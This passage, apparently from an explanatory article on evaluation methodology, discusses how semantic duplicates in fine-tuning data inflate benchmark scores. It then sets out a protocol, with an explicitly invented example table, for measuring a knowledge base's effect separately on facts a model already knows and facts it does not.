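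To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples. In one version, they replaced 500 of the examples with semantic duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. Each duplicated question had four duplicates, the rate they had estimated from MBPP. After ten passes over the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models trained on the version with duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained on clean examples.

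These figures need some caution. The duplication rate was realistic for each question, but the researchers duplicated 125 questions at once, so 5% of the training examples imitated a single test. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. In a separate experiment, semantic duplicates barely helped on the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, and one kind lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Fine-tuning on similar but non-duplicate texts didn't noticeably raise MuSR scores, which suggests that the gains came from shared content rather than a shared topic.

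The study tested programming and reasoning, where a model can learn a method from one problem and use it to solve another. A model can't work out Petrarch's birthplace from Dante's, so the gain on factual questions without duplicates would probably be smaller. But any sentence that gives Dante's birthplace counts as a semantic duplicate of a question about it.

The results also matter for tests built from invented facts. A developer can regenerate an imaginary world with new names, but a model trained on earlier versions may have learned how the test's questions work. Its accuracy without documents would stay near zero while its accuracy with them rose, so the knowledge base would appear to have improved when only the model had changed.

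### A protocol for testing a knowledge base

No single check can prove that a fact was absent from training. A researcher can instead measure what the model knows and report the effect of the knowledge base separately for known and unknown facts:

1. Record the exact model, its training cutoff and the date of the test. If the training text is public, search it for documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each question.
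2. Ask each question closed-book about ten times, with different wordings and some reversed questions. Tell the model to give its best guess. Label each fact as known, sometimes recalled or unknown, and keep all the questions.
3. Ask every question again under four conditions: without documents, with the gold documents, with the knowledge base, and with documents altered to give a plausible wrong answer. Allow the same amount of reasoning each time.
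4. Report the results for each group of facts with the number of questions in it, and repeat the labelling for every model.

If a panel of models helped choose the questions, the report should also name the models and state the selection rule, as Li recommends. It should make clear whether the selection used any of the scored answers.

The table shows invented results for 200 questions.

| Correct answers | No documents | Gold documents | Knowledge base | Wrong documents |
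|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known (120 questions) | 116 | 118 | 114 | 78 |
| Sometimes recalled (20 questions) | 8 | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Unknown (60 questions) | 1 | 51 | 36 | 0 |
| All (200 questions) | 125 | 187 | 165 | 81 |

The knowledge base raises overall accuracy from 62.5% to 82.5%. On the unknown facts it adds 35 correct answers out of 60, or 58 points, and on the known facts it gives two fewer. Even the gold documents add only two correct answers on the known facts.

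Of the 60 unknown facts, the model misses 9 even with the gold documents, so either it misreads the documents or the questions are faulty. It misses another 15 with the knowledge base, probably because the search didn't find the right document. When given the wrong documents, the model wrongly answers 38 of the 116 questions it got right from memory, so the developer should be careful about what goes into the knowledge base.

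Now suppose that a different knowledge base gives 116, 9 and 3 correct answers in the three groups, for a total of 128 and a gain of only 1.5 points. The model lacked 60 of the facts and could use 51 of those when it had the gold documents, so the gain is small because the knowledge base did not supply them, not because the model already knew them. If the model had answered only three or four of the unknown questions even with the gold documents, the test would be suspect, because it could not have detected a good knowledge base.

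Small groups limit what such a table can show. With 60 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 12 points, and a loss of two answers among the known facts could easily be chance. Running each condition several times would show how much the answers vary from run to run, but only more questions can narrow the margin that comes from the choice of facts.

The same design works for knowledge injection. The model trained on the facts replaces the knowledge base, and a model trained for equally long on unrelated facts replaces the condition with wrong documents. This second model is similar to the random-fact control in the tests of ERNIE and similar systems.
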